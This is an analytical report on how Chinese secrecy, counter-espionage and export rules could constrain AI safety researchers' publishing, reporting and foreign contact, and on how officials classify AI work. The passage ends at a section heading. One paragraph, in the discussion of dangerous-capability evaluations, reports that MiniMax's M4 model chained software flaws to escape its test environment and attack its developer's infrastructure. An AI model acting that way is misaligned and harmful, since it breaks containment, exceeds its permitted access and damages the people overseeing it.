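# Secrecy and counter-espionage law as constraints on Chinese AI researchers

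## Chinese AI safety researchers and the laws that bear on them

Several Chinese laws limit what a researcher in China may publish, report to others or carry abroad. The two most important are the Law on Guarding State Secrets (the State Secrets Law), in a version that took effect in 2024, and the Counter-espionage Law, in a version that took effect in 2023. Both can apply to people who work on artificial intelligence, though neither is specifically about it. Export controls on technology and rules on who may leave the country impose further limits.

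Some of those people research AI safety, which covers whether advanced AI systems behave as intended, what dangerous abilities they have, and how to prevent harm. Most of this work is unclassified today. The question is how these researchers would be affected if the Chinese state led a programme to build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, and classified the work. Such a programme may never exist. The text of the law is public, and there is some reporting on how officials apply it, but anything about life inside a classified AI programme is inference.

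### Who does the research

The best recent count comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety. Its July 2026 report counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia's earlier report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), gave an average of nearly 15 papers a month. It also identified 11 key research groups, compared with 28 in the 2026 edition. A single month can be unusual, and the 2024 figure is a six-month average, but the growth in papers is too large to be explained by those differences alone.

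These are counts of papers and groups, and nobody seems to have published a count of Chinese AI safety researchers. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports 30,000 active AI researchers of all kinds in China, of whom safety specialists are presumably a small fraction.

Universities account for 20 of the 28 key groups. Tsinghua University in Beijing is the most prominent, partly because it is the hub of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA dates from February 2025 and describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It is much more loosely organized than the British or American institute. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as a coalition of existing institutions, with an official address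 and telephone number at Tsinghua.

Shanghai AI Laboratory stands out among state-backed laboratories for having co-authored roughly one in ten of the papers that Concordia counted. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* describes its main aim as supporting the Chinese AI industry and contributing technical breakthroughs. Safety is not its stated focus, but it also built OpenCompass, a widely used platform for testing models, and SALAD-Bench, a set of safety tests. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, has influence through its leading role in an industry alliance. The Beijing AI Safety Institute and the payments company Ant Group were also active in 2026, according to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #26*.

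Company teams are harder to judge. In October 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a department for alignment and preparedness within Seed, its AI research arm. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), the Chinese outlet The Paper called it the first such department at a frontier laboratory in China. It is small so far, with a recruitment target of ten researchers, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). Other companies do some safety work without a dedicated department, but Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, observe that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority in its own right.

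The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had a result published at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but their reasons are more likely commercial than legal, since these are ordinary products on open sale. The figure is still a useful baseline because much Chinese safety testing, if it happens, already goes unpublished without being classified.

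China has few independent non-profits working on AI safety. Nick Corvino's essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, discussed by EconoTimes, describes independent safety researchers as having "basically no money". Foreign charities cannot easily fund them, because Chinese law requires these charities either to register an office or to work with a Chinese partner and send the money through that partner's bank account. So most people in the field work for a public university, a state-backed laboratory or a large company. Where they work affects their legal obligations, because many secrecy duties apply through the employer.

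### Publishing, raising concerns and foreign contact

Safety research depends on three activities that secrecy can restrict.

The first is publishing. A claim that a model is safe, or that a test catches a dangerous ability, is worth little until others have tried to disprove it. Chinese safety research also matters outside China, because many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes widespread global adoption of these models. A flaw that a researcher in Shanghai finds and publishes may therefore be present in software running in Brazil or Germany.

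Raising concerns matters when safety information goes unpublished. An engineer at a developer may be one of a handful of people who know that a model did badly in a test, or that managers skipped the test. If that person cannot safely tell a regulator, a board or the public, nobody outside will learn of it in time. In 2025, *AI Safety in China #20* covered a draft AI law by Chinese legal scholars that added provisions to protect whistleblowers, though the draft has no legal force.

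AI safety researchers need contact with foreign colleagues because the risks and the methods for measuring them cross borders. They compare tests, warn one another of new failures and try to agree on what level of ability should count as dangerous. The international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio (2026) chaired also depends on this contact. It synthesizes existing research, so it can cover only what its contributors are able to see, and its advisory panel includes a Chinese nominee. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #82* that the American and Chinese governments have started a dialogue on AI, but officials still need technical people who can talk to each other.

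### The ranks of Chinese law

Whether a restriction binds a researcher, and whether anyone can contest it, depends partly on the kind of document that contains it. China Justice Observer's *How Many Laws Are There in China?* lists four levels, from highest to lowest: the constitution, more than 200 laws, national regulations, and local and departmental regulations. The documents relevant to a researcher are statutes, State Council regulations, ministry rules, and unpublished instructions, which are outside the official ranking.

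Either the National People's Congress, China's national legislature, or its Standing Committee, a smaller body that meets between the yearly full sessions, can pass a statute. The president then signs an order to promulgate it. NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature, calls this step a formality because the president has no veto. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) followed this route. The Standing Committee adopted the revision on 27 February 2024, and it took effect on 1 May.

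The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) allows the State Council, China's cabinet, to make regulations that implement a statute or fall within the council's constitutional powers (Article 72). The premier signs them, and the government must publish them promptly (Articles 77 and 78). The regulation that implements the State Secrets Law has 74 articles and took effect on 1 September 2024, according to Xinhua's *China unveils rules for implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024).

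Ministries and similar agencies issue rules, which must also be published (Article 97). Where a matter falls to two departments, they may issue a rule jointly, as the science ministry and the secrecy authority did in 2015 for scientific and technological secrets. Under Article 91, a ministry rule may not reduce citizens' rights or add to their duties without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation, decision or order.

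Statutes prevail over State Council regulations, and both prevail over ministry rules (Article 99). Ministry rules have equal rank, and the State Council decides between them if they conflict (Articles 102 and 106). For example, if the secrecy authority and the Commerce Ministry issued conflicting rules on sending model parameters abroad, the State Council would decide which applied.

Unpublished instructions, such as a ministry's internal notice to the universities it supervises or an official's spoken request to a company's management, have no place in this hierarchy. Read strictly, Article 91 should stop a ministry from creating new duties this way, since even a published rule needs a higher legal basis to do so. In practice the protection is weaker. That basis may be a State Council "decision" or "order", which Article 78 does not require to be published because it covers only regulations.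 An employer can also turn an official's request into a staff policy, in which case there is no ministry rule for Article 91 to restrict.

Researchers also have little remedy. A citizen who thinks that a State Council regulation violates a statute may write to the Standing Committee and recommend a review (Article 110). That article does not cover ministry rules, which the State Council itself may change or annul (Article 108). Neither procedure covers an instruction that the researcher has never seen.

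### Which body does what

The National Administration of State Secrets Protection runs the secrecy system. It drafts rules, inspects organisations that hold secrets and supervises how they classify information. *Classified information in China*, an encyclopaedia article, pairs the administration with the Communist Party's Central Secrecy Commission. The same office serves both, so Party and government direction come from one place. China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024) reports that the administration's officials explained the 2024 regulation to the public together with the Justice Ministry, and said leaks and thefts were becoming more diverse and harder to see as secrets move onto networks.

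The Ministry of State Security is China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service. It and its local bureaus investigate espionage and are the main enforcers of the Counter-espionage Law. The ministry also advises the public about AI. In March 2026 it issued a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on the risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent that had become popular in China, and the phrase drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. The manual was a consumer warning, unrelated to policing researchers, but it shows that the ministry considers AI part of its remit.

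The Ministry of Commerce administers export controls, including a list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. These controls can apply to know-how that is not secret. They are also changing. In late October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* published an analysis of new Chinese export controls on AI. According to its headline, the new controls did not mean the end of open-weight models.

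The National Immigration Administration, part of the Ministry of Public Security, handles ordinary passports and checks travellers at the border. It often carries out another body's decisions, so a traveller turned back at the airport may have to look elsewhere for the reason. Some of the press-reported travel curbs on AI researchers seem to start with the employer or a local government.

### Basic terms

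Translations of Chinese secrecy law differ, particularly for the three levels of classification. The definition of a state secret below follows the Chinese text of Article 2 of the State Secrets Law in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024).

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| State secret (国家秘密) | A matter bearing on national security and interests, which an authority has designated by legal procedure and which only certain people may know for a set time |
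| Top secret, highly secret, secret (绝密, 机密, 秘密) | The three levels of classification, from most to least sensitive |
| Scientific and technological secret | A state secret in a science plan, project or result, under special rules of 2015 |
| Work secret (工作秘密) | Information that is not a state secret but whose leak would have some adverse effect |
| Unit (单位) | The organisation a person works for; in secrecy law, a state body or an organisation that handles state secrets |
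| Secret-related personnel (涉密人员) | People in posts that handle state secrets, in three grades: core, important and general |
| Post-employment secrecy period (脱密期) | The time after leaving such a post during which limits on jobs and foreign travel continue |
| Secrecy review | The check a unit must make, before it releases information, that the material contains no state secret |
| Exit approval | Permission that a person must obtain before travelling abroad |
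| Exit ban | An official decision that a named person may not leave China |

Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* points out that the State Secrets Law leaves work secrets to separate rules, which apply mainly to government agencies and related bodies. Officials had to keep work secrets as well as state secrets long before the law's 2024 revision, under the Civil Servant Law of 2005. A researcher who advises a ministry, or who works at a laboratory close to one, could plausibly be subject to these rules without ever handling a classified document.

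### Open work today

Nobody outside the Chinese government can measure how much AI work is classified, because classified projects do not appear in counts of papers. The visible work is open enough to surprise some foreign visitors. Concordia AI runs a public website that scores 47 frontier models, Chinese and foreign, on their capability and on their safety in areas such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It publishes the results in Chinese and English "without apparent difficulty", according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast host's account of a visit in 2026. The results reflect poorly on Chinese developers, whose models were rated easier to misuse than the leading American ones.

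A state-led programme could change this. The government might classify only the most capable models and the data centres used to train them, and leave university research alone. It might also classify the tests, on the ground that records of what a model can do and how its safeguards fail are sensitive. Safety researchers would then come under the secrecy rules even if they had never built a model. Which of these the law allows depends first on how broadly it defines a state secret.

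## What counts as a state secret, and whether AI research can be one

Under Article 2 of the State Secrets Law, a matter is a state secret only if its content is sensitive and an authority has designated it as secret through legal procedure. If a laboratory finds that its model can help with a cyberattack, the finding is not a state secret until someone with the power to classify it does so, although the laboratory may have to protect it while it waits for a decision.

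Article 13 lists seven categories of state secret:

- major decisions on state affairs
- national defence and the armed forces
- diplomacy and foreign affairs, including secrets that China has promised other countries to keep
- economic and social development
- science and technology
- state security work and criminal investigations
- anything else that the National Administration of State Secrets Protection decides to add

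Officials must classify a matter in one of these categories if a leak might harm the country's security and interests in politics, the economy, defence, foreign affairs or a similar field. Secrets of political parties also count if they meet the same conditions.

Not much falls outside these categories. Frontier AI would fit under science and technology or economic development, and under defence if the army used it, so officials would hardly need the catch-all. The wording is also somewhat circular, because the category "secret matters in science and technology" leaves open what makes a scientific matter secret.

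### The lists behind the categories

More detailed lists are supposed to settle that. The secrecy administration draws them up, alone or with the central body in charge of the relevant field (Article 15). Article 12 of the State Council's implementing regulation, *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), requires a list to give the name of each secret matter, its level of secrecy, how long it stays secret, who may know it and what rank of organisation produces it.

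The Chinese government's *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密目录* (2020), a catalogue of state secrets in surveying and mapping, has 26 entries, three of them withheld from the public. Under one entry, the algorithm and parameters of an approved technique for protecting secrets in geographic data are highly secret. The accompanying rules, the Ministry of Natural Resources and National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密范围的规定* (2020), list damage to the field's core technology as one ground for classifying information at the secret level. So in a field with many civilian uses, officials have already classified an algorithm and treat the loss of technological strength as a harm.

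AI may have its own list. Outsiders would not necessarily know, because Article 15 requires publication only "within the relevant range", meaning to the people concerned. A list's contents can also be secret under Article 8 of the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the classification rules in force since 1 May 2025.

### Levels and time limits

A secret's classification level depends on how much harm officials expect from a leak (Article 14). The level affects how long the information usually stays secret (Article 20) and how senior a body must be to classify it (Article 17).

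| Level | Expected harm from a leak | Usual maximum term | State bodies that may classify at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Especially serious | 30 years | Central and provincial |
| Highly secret | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city |
| Secret | Ordinary | 10 years | Central, provincial and city |

One English text of the National People's Congress law calls the lower two levels "secret" and "confidential", so "secret" there means highly secret here.

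Article 20 allows exceptions to the time limits. Of the 23 mapping entries that the Chinese government published, 22 have a "long-term" period with no end date. An organisation may use that label only where a list provides for it, and needs permission from the central body that made the list to declassify the matter. The limits do apply to ordinary secrets, but even ten years is a very long time in AI. Earlier release is possible because organisations must review their secrets every year and release those whose publication would no longer do harm (Article 24). They may also extend a term before it runs out.

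### What changed in 2024

The 2010 version of the law already contained the definition, the seven categories, the three levels and the 30-, 20- and 10-year periods, as NPC Observer's side-by-side text shows. Scientific research could therefore be classified before the 2024 revision.

Most of the changes concern procedure. The lists must now follow principles of necessity and reasonableness. Review must be annual rather than "regular", and officials can face discipline if neglecting it has serious consequences. Organisations that are able to may mark the "secret points" in a document, which should help others to see which parts they can safely reuse. Under the 2025 rules, however, a matter with several secret points still takes the highest level and the longest term among them. Geopolitechs is therefore a little optimistic in considering marking a move towards precision on the grounds that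 one sensitive sentence need no longer make a whole document secret.

The 2024 law also added provisions on combined data and on work secrets, both discussed below. It was still the latest version in March 2026, the date of *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法（仮訳）* (2026), a Japanese translation by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency.

### Who classifies, and how

The central, provincial and city bodies in the table can make an original classification, which is the first decision that a matter is secret. The police and state security agencies have separate authority to classify matters within their own work, so the Ministry of State Security could presumably classify the results of its own tests on a model.

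A university or company normally has no power to classify information, but it can obtain it. Under the National Administration of State Secrets Protection's 2025 rules, a body with classification power may delegate it to an organisation that produces an average of at least six listed secrets a year over three years. It may also delegate the power over a particular matter to an organisation doing classified work on its behalf. The delegation must be in writing and usually lasts no more than five years, and the recipient cannot delegate the power further.

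Delegation to lower-level authorities predates the 2024 revision, although Morrison Foerster's client alert *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* describes it as a change made that year. The revision added a fallback that lets the national or a provincial secrecy administration grant the power directly when the normal route is unavailable. The 2025 rules give the example of an organisation that has no superior body or no clearly responsible ministry. A private AI company could easily be in that position.

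Suppose a ministry pays a laboratory to train a model, the laboratory has the power to classify secrets, and a list covers the training method. As soon as the secret comes into being, the employee handling the work must propose a level, a term and the people who may know it. The head of the laboratory, or someone the head has appointed, then approves the proposal, and the laboratory keeps a written record of the grounds. Neither the employee nor the approver may choose a higher or lower level than the list gives. The laboratory marks the document with the level and the term.

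Derivative classification applies to work that builds on an existing secret. Under Article 18 of the State Council regulation, an organisation must carry over the original level, term and circle of access if its own material

- is identical to the classified matter,
- involves one of its secret points,
- summarises, edits or elaborates it, or
- falls under an express instruction from the original classifier.

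An organisation needs no classification power to do this.

Safety research is especially exposed to derivative classification. A university team that tests a classified model may produce only graphs and examples of failures. If these fill in details of the classified project, the university must classify them, without having to assess whether they would do harm by themselves. However, under the 2025 rules, material that does not summarise, edit or elaborate the secret should not inherit its status. The team could argue that this exempts a general lesson about how to test models, but that argument would be harder to make for a table of results.

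### Waiting for a decision, and disputing one

If a list covers a matter but the organisation that produced it lacks the power to classify, the organisation must protect the material before any decision is made. It must also immediately refer the classification question to a superior body, or failing that to the responsible ministry or the secrecy administration. The referral rules set no deadline for the answer.

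Frontier AI is so new that the lists may well omit some of its results. Article 25 of the regulation covers matters that meet the law's definition but appear on no list. The organisation proposes a secrecy level, a term and who may have access, protects the material accordingly, and reports it within ten working days. The secrecy administration then has another ten working days to decide. Proposed top secrets and all proposals from central bodies go to the national administration, and the rest go to the provincial one. A safety result could therefore be held back for about four weeks even if the administration decides it was never secret. That delay is tolerable for a journal article, but much less so for a warning about a model due for release within a week.

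An organisation that thinks a classification is wrong may raise an objection with the body that made it, and then with the secrecy administration (Article 26). In the meantime everyone must apply the highest level that any side has claimed. Only organisations can use this procedure, so a researcher who disagrees has to persuade an employer to object. Superior bodies and the secrecy administration can also correct mistakes on their own initiative.

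The employer has limited reason to avoid unnecessary secrecy. The law threatens discipline for classifying too much as well as too little, but in both cases only after serious consequences. Leaking a secret can be a crime, but a manager at a state laboratory seems unlikely to suffer much for keeping a test result secret unnecessarily, at least while nobody outside knows about it.

### When harmless data add up to a secret

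Article 36, also new in 2024, covers data that become secret when collected or linked. Organisations must manage such data securely, and the secrecy administrations must set up controls against leaks of this kind. The secrecy administration's 2025 rules add a test for cases not on any list. If the combined data reach "a certain accuracy or scale" and would meet the law's conditions for a state secret, the organisation must protect them and ask the central body in charge of the field for a decision (Article 35).

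Neither the law nor these rules set numerical limits, but the Chinese government's mapping list sets some. Aerial or satellite images corrected to map scale, taken outside military zones, are secret if they cover a continuous area of more than 25 square kilometres and have a ground resolution finer than half a metre. A single image of a smaller area falls below that threshold.

AI safety has no obvious equivalent of the 25-square-kilometre threshold. A researcher might assemble a database of unpatched weaknesses in many Chinese models, each of which a user had already mentioned online, and an official might decide that the collection amounted to a guide for attackers. The researcher could reply that the parts were public, and the bar on classifying published matters would support that reply, but it is less clear that the bar protects a new compilation. Training datasets raise the same difficulty,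 particularly if they contain maps, images of infrastructure or government records.

### The test for science and technology

The *科学技术保密规定* (2015), issued by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the National Administration of State Secrets Protection, sets a more specific test for scientific work. The 2025 classification rules repealed two older sets of rules, but not this one. Defence science has separate rules.

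Under Article 9, officials must classify a scientific matter that bears on national security and interests if a leak might

- weaken the country's defence or its ability to keep public order,
- lower the international competitiveness of its science and technology,
- hold back long-term economic and social development, or
- damage the country's reputation, rights and interests, or foreign relations.

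Article 11 forbids classification if the matter

- is already public in China or abroad,
- is difficult to keep within a controlled circle,
- has no international competitiveness and does not affect defence or public order, or
- is a traditional craft that has already spread or that depends on natural conditions.

Competitiveness is by far the broadest of these grounds, because leaking almost any valuable unpublished AI discovery would help a foreign rival and reduce China's advantage. Formally, the matter must also bear on national security and interests, but "interests" can be read broadly. In practice, the bar on classifying matters already public probably protects good research from classification more than the list of harms does. Under Article 10, scientific matters also should not in principle be top secret unless a leak would do especially serious damage.

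The rules apply to individuals as well as organisations. An individual who completes a result that meets Article 9 must protect it and, once testing has found it mature and reliable, submit it to the provincial science authority for classification (Article 15). This would cover a researcher with no employer, though it is hard to see how the authorities would learn of the result unless the researcher told them.

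### Four kinds of AI work

A national list of science secrets might settle some of the cases below. Without it, one can only apply the published legal provisions, which officials might interpret differently.

**A training recipe** is the combination of data, settings and steps that a developer uses to train a model. An unpublished recipe is the clearest candidate for classification, because a leak would help competitors and Article 19 of the 2015 rules lists key technical know-how, parameters and processes among the things that a scientific secret may need to protect. A recipe could probably still be classified even if some of its ingredients were public. In a trade secret case described by 吴 and 郑 (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, the defendant argued that a recommendation algorithm could not be a trade secret because it used a published model. The lawyers conclude from the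 case that an algorithm built on an existing model can still qualify for protection. State secrecy is a different area of law, but officials could reason in the same way.

Company ownership is a more serious obstacle to classification. AI firms commonly treat their algorithms, training code and datasets as trade secrets, and under Article 29 of the 2025 rules, trade secrets must not become state secrets. Taken literally, this would prevent officials from classifying any private company's trade secrets. I would be surprised if officials accepted that. They could read the article more narrowly, to mean that commercial value alone does not justify classification but that trade secrets which also affect national security can be classified. A state-led programme could avoid the dispute by classifying the work from the start, since the 2015 rules require organisations to consider classification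 when they approve a project.

Officials can also restrict a recipe without classifying it. The Ministry of Science and Technology's standard for marking research project reports, *科技报告保密等级代码与标识*, has a "restricted" grade below the three levels of state secret. This grade covers reports containing know-how or sensitive information and temporarily limits their circulation.

The 2015 rules bar classifying an open-weight model that has already been released, both because it is public and because nobody can control who has copies of it. If the model had been secret before its release, the body that classified it would have to declassify it early, because the material had spread too widely to be recovered (Article 21).

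A stolen model is a slightly harder case because the 2025 rules exempt matters that have "lawfully" become public, which would exclude a theft, while the 2015 rules require only that the matter be public. But the 2025 rules also bar classification when nobody can control who knows, so a model that thousands of people had downloaded should be exempt under either set of rules. The methods used to build the model, and any stronger version the company had kept private, could still be classified.

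The government has other ways to restrict future models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on exports and tougher penalties for stealing AI technology.

**A general interpretability method.** Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. A method that works on any model, and that its inventors have already published, cannot be a scientific secret. Before publication, its status is less certain. A technique that helps engineers find faults may also help them build better models, which would give it some competitive value. But most such methods have only a remote connection to national security, and this is probably the safest of the four kinds of work.

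The position changes if researchers develop the method on a classified model. The aims, technical route and process of a classified project can all be secret under Article 19 of the 2015 rules. Figures that reveal the model's structure would probably have to stay secret. The researchers might be able to publish the method itself if they demonstrated it again on an open-weight model and left out everything they learned from the classified one, but it would still have to pass secrecy review.

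The arguments for secrecy and for publication are both strong when an evaluation finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model. A report that a model can break into a power company's network might help an attacker, reveal what China can do, or embarrass the country abroad. Each of these fits one of the harms in Article 9. None of the bars to classification in Article 11 clearly applies, because the result is unpublished, few people know it, and it concerns security.

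China's leaders see AI models' ability to find software vulnerabilities as a matter of national security. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that some countries and organisations could find vulnerabilities rapidly and in large numbers, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen was writing about American models, but an official who shares his concern could well want to keep a similar finding about a Chinese model secret, either to avoid giving attackers a hint or to preserve an advantage.

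A private company's statement that its model has a dangerous ability, however, is evidently not automatically secret. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that the start-up MiniMax disclosed that its M4 model had broken modern cryptographic schemes with no previously reported public breaks. M4 had also combined software flaws to escape from its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax withheld some capabilities from the public release and planned to offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions. The state-run Global Times, which published the article, presented the disclosures as responsible conduct.

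Researchers in a classified programme could cite Article 29 of the secrecy administration's 2025 rules, which forbids classifying matters that need to be widely known to the public. They could also propose marking only the attack details as secret points and publishing the general finding. Both proposals seem sensible, but the organisation would be free to reject them.

### Work secrets

Information that is not a state secret may still be a work secret. Article 64 of the State Secrets Law limits work secrets to matters that an organisation produces or obtains while performing its functions. The organisation must take the measures necessary to protect them, and under Article 73 of the State Council regulation each central body draws up a list of work secrets for its field.

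The October 2023 draft said that organisations "shall determine" such matters to be work secrets and make someone responsible for managing them, as NPC Observer's comparison shows. The final text drops that formal duty to designate and refers instead to separate rules. It is also vaguer about what counts as a work secret. The draft required that a leak would obstruct the organisation's work or adversely affect national security or the public interest, whereas the final text requires only some adverse effect, without saying on what.

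Commentators disagree about whom the provision mainly affects. Morrison Foerster says it expands the range of protected information, and advises foreign companies that deal with Chinese government bodies, or with businesses holding state secrets, to take precautions in case they receive work secrets. Geopolitechs sees the provision mainly as a duty on government staff. It compares the provision with the American category of "controlled unclassified information", which lets agencies protect sensitive material that does not merit classification. But it concedes that the wording is partly ambiguous, and urges the government not to extend the duty to ordinary citizens and businesses.

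The narrower view fits the text better, but even on that view the rules cover some universities. Article 64 binds state bodies and "units", which Article 7 defines as organisations involved with state secrets. This includes a university that holds secrets, even though its professors are not civil servants. If a ministry sent such a university an unpublished assessment of a company's safety practices, the assessment could be a work secret that the university would have to protect. In serious cases, Article 73 provides for discipline of the people responsible. Article 64 places no direct duty on an independent researcher who hears about the assessment.

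### The Xue Feng case

All these procedures assume that classification comes before disclosure. In the case of Xue Feng, an American geologist, it seems to have come afterwards.

Xue worked for IHS Energy, a consulting firm in Colorado. According to *Beijing Court Sentences American Geologist to Eight Years for State Secrets* (2010), an analysis by the US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, he allegedly helped IHS buy a commercial database in 2005. It contained the locations and reserves of 32,115 oil wells and prospecting sites, most of them owned by the state-controlled company PetroChina. Xue disappeared into custody in November 2007, and in July 2010 a Beijing court sentenced him to eight years in prison and fined him 200,000 yuan. JURIST's *China court convicts US geologist for selling state secrets* (2010) lists the offences as collecting intelligence and illegally providing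 state secrets. It reports that Xue sold the database to IHS himself, so the two accounts differ on his role.

The evidence that officials classified the database only after the sale is decent but not conclusive. The claim comes chiefly from the Dui Hua Foundation, an American human rights group, whose researcher Joshua Rosenzweig qualified it with "as I understand it" in China Economic Review's *US geologist gets 8 years under state secrets law*. JURIST's *US geologist appeals China state secrets conviction* (2010) reports that Xue's lawyer contested the classification on appeal.

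Xue was tried under an older version of the law, and a defendant today would have somewhat better arguments. The 2025 rules expressly forbid classifying information that is already lawfully public, and Xue's database was reportedly on open sale. But when investigators or a court need to know whether leaked material is a state secret, the national or provincial secrecy administration decides (Article 53). It has 30 days, which it can extend by another 30, not counting time spent consulting experts. The article does not limit this appraisal to material already marked as secret. The CECC, citing a 2007 study by Human Rights in China, adds that courts cannot question an agency's decision to classify.

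The CECC also observes that the boundary between commercial information and state secrets is unclear. In 2009 Chinese authorities accused four employees of the mining company Rio Tinto of stealing state secrets, then a month later reduced the charges to bribery and infringing commercial secrets. AI developers hold a lot of information that is similarly hard to classify.

Xue's case involved oil data and a foreign buyer, so it is only a limited guide to how the law applies to AI research. A researcher who posts a paper after an employer has approved it is in a much stronger position than Xue was. The case is more comparable to that of someone who privately sends a foreign company unpublished test results from a state laboratory and relies on the first page having no secrecy stamp. Xue's conviction also covered intelligence, which the secrecy administration can appraise alongside state secrets.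 Material can count as intelligence even if it was never classified.

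## Researchers who hold secrets: vetting, travel approval and leaving the job

Everyone in China has a duty to keep state secrets (Article 5 of the State Secrets Law), but people whose jobs involve handling them, known as secret-related personnel, face much heavier restrictions on travel and employment.

People count as secret-related personnel if they hold a post their employer has designated as secret-related. Article 50 of the Chinese government's implementing regulation requires each organisation to decide which posts to designate. A tester in a designated post has the status even if he has yet to open a classified file. A university researcher who overhears a classified test result must keep it to herself, but hearing it does not make her secret-related personnel.

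### Vetting and grading

Before anyone takes up a secret-related post, the employer's personnel department must vet them. Candidates have to answer truthfully, and their former employers, universities and local authorities must cooperate. The police and state security agencies can help if the employer asks. An employer may not appoint someone who fails, and must repeat the vetting periodically. Those who pass take secrecy training and sign an undertaking.

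The law itself asks only for competence and "good political quality and conduct". Employers' own rules are more informative. Nanchang Hangkong University, an aeronautics university that does weapons research, issued a set in 2018. They predate the current law, and a civilian AI laboratory might be more lenient. They exclude candidates who, among other things,

- lack Chinese nationality, or have permanent or long-term residence rights abroad,
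- have received a punishment for taking part in protests against the Party or state, or for statements that damaged their reputation,
- have close ties to overseas organisations or people with a "complex political background", if the authorities have recorded the candidate as politically suspect,
- have a criminal record, or
- have a spouse who has emigrated.

A Chinese researcher who came home from California with a green card would therefore fail vetting, whatever her views. A past foreign grant is not on the list of automatic exclusions, but the university's vetting form asks for the source and amount of any foreign funding, and someone who accepts such funding after appointment can lose the post. Some AI safety researchers may well have foreign grants to declare.

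Article 43 of the law bases a person's grade (core, important or general) on how deeply their work involves secrets. At Nanchang Hangkong, someone with two secret-related posts gets the higher grade, and the grades work roughly as follows.

| Grade | Typical research role | Repeat vetting | Who approves a work trip abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Leaders and core technical staff of top secret projects | Every year | A university leader and a higher authority |
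| Important | Leaders and core technical staff of highly secret projects | Every three years | A university leader |
| General | Staff on key projects at the secret level | Every five years | The head of the person's college or office |

Administrators can have the status too. The university's general grade includes people who manage the funding or archives of classified projects.

### How the status reaches a private company

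Most staff at a private AI company do not hold secret-related posts today, but a government contract could give them one. An organisation that commissions classified work must sign a secrecy agreement with the company and set secrecy requirements (Article 42). It must also set the classification level, sign agreements with the individuals concerned and supervise the work throughout (Article 49 of the regulation).

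Some kinds of work require a secrecy qualification, a licence that the secrecy authorities grant after a review. Article 41 lists four: producing, copying, repairing or destroying classified media; integrating classified information systems; weapons research and production; and building secret military facilities. The list is open-ended. It doesn't mention training a civilian AI model, but it probably covers building the classified computer system that the model runs on. For other classified work, the client only has to check that the company is competent and can manage secrets. A private developer could therefore join a classified AI programme without a licence if its part of the work stayed outside the licensed categories.

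A company with a qualification may not subcontract classified work to a company that lacks the appropriate qualification (regulation, Article 48). This could exclude small outside groups that test models, however good their tests are.

Article 47 of the regulation requires any company doing classified work, licensed or not, to have existed as a legal entity in China for at least a year, to have no criminal record, and to have had no leak in the past year. The employees who do the work must also be Chinese nationals unless the state provides otherwise. Article 44 leaves some room for exceptions by allowing an organisation to give a foreign employee access to secrets after a review and a secrecy agreement. Still, a company that took on a classified model would probably find it easier to move its foreign safety staff to other work.

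The law firm Baker McKenzie did not expect the 2024 law to substantially affect the ordinary business of most multinationals, but its *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) advises companies in strategic sectors, including high technology, to tighten their data management.

### Permission to travel

Secret-related personnel need approval to leave the country (Article 45). The employer's personnel department and secrecy office each give an opinion, and the body with authority over the person's staffing or foreign affairs matters then decides (regulation, Article 52). The traveller must have had secrecy training and must promptly report relevant circumstances abroad. The article does not define "relevant" or specify whether a report after returning is prompt enough.

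The authorities must refuse permission if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Article 45 does not oblige them to approve a trip that poses no such risk, and it sets no deadline for an answer. A researcher invited to a workshop three weeks away could miss it because no answer came in time.

Employers can go much further. Nanchang Hangkong bars private trips in principle, so a holiday or a family visit needs special circumstances as well as approval. Within seven working days of returning, travellers must hand in their travel documents and a handwritten form stating whether they had unapproved contact with foreign organisations or individuals. A researcher who attended an AI safety conference could easily have to report such contact, because much of the useful exchange there happens in informal conversations.

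### Leaving the job

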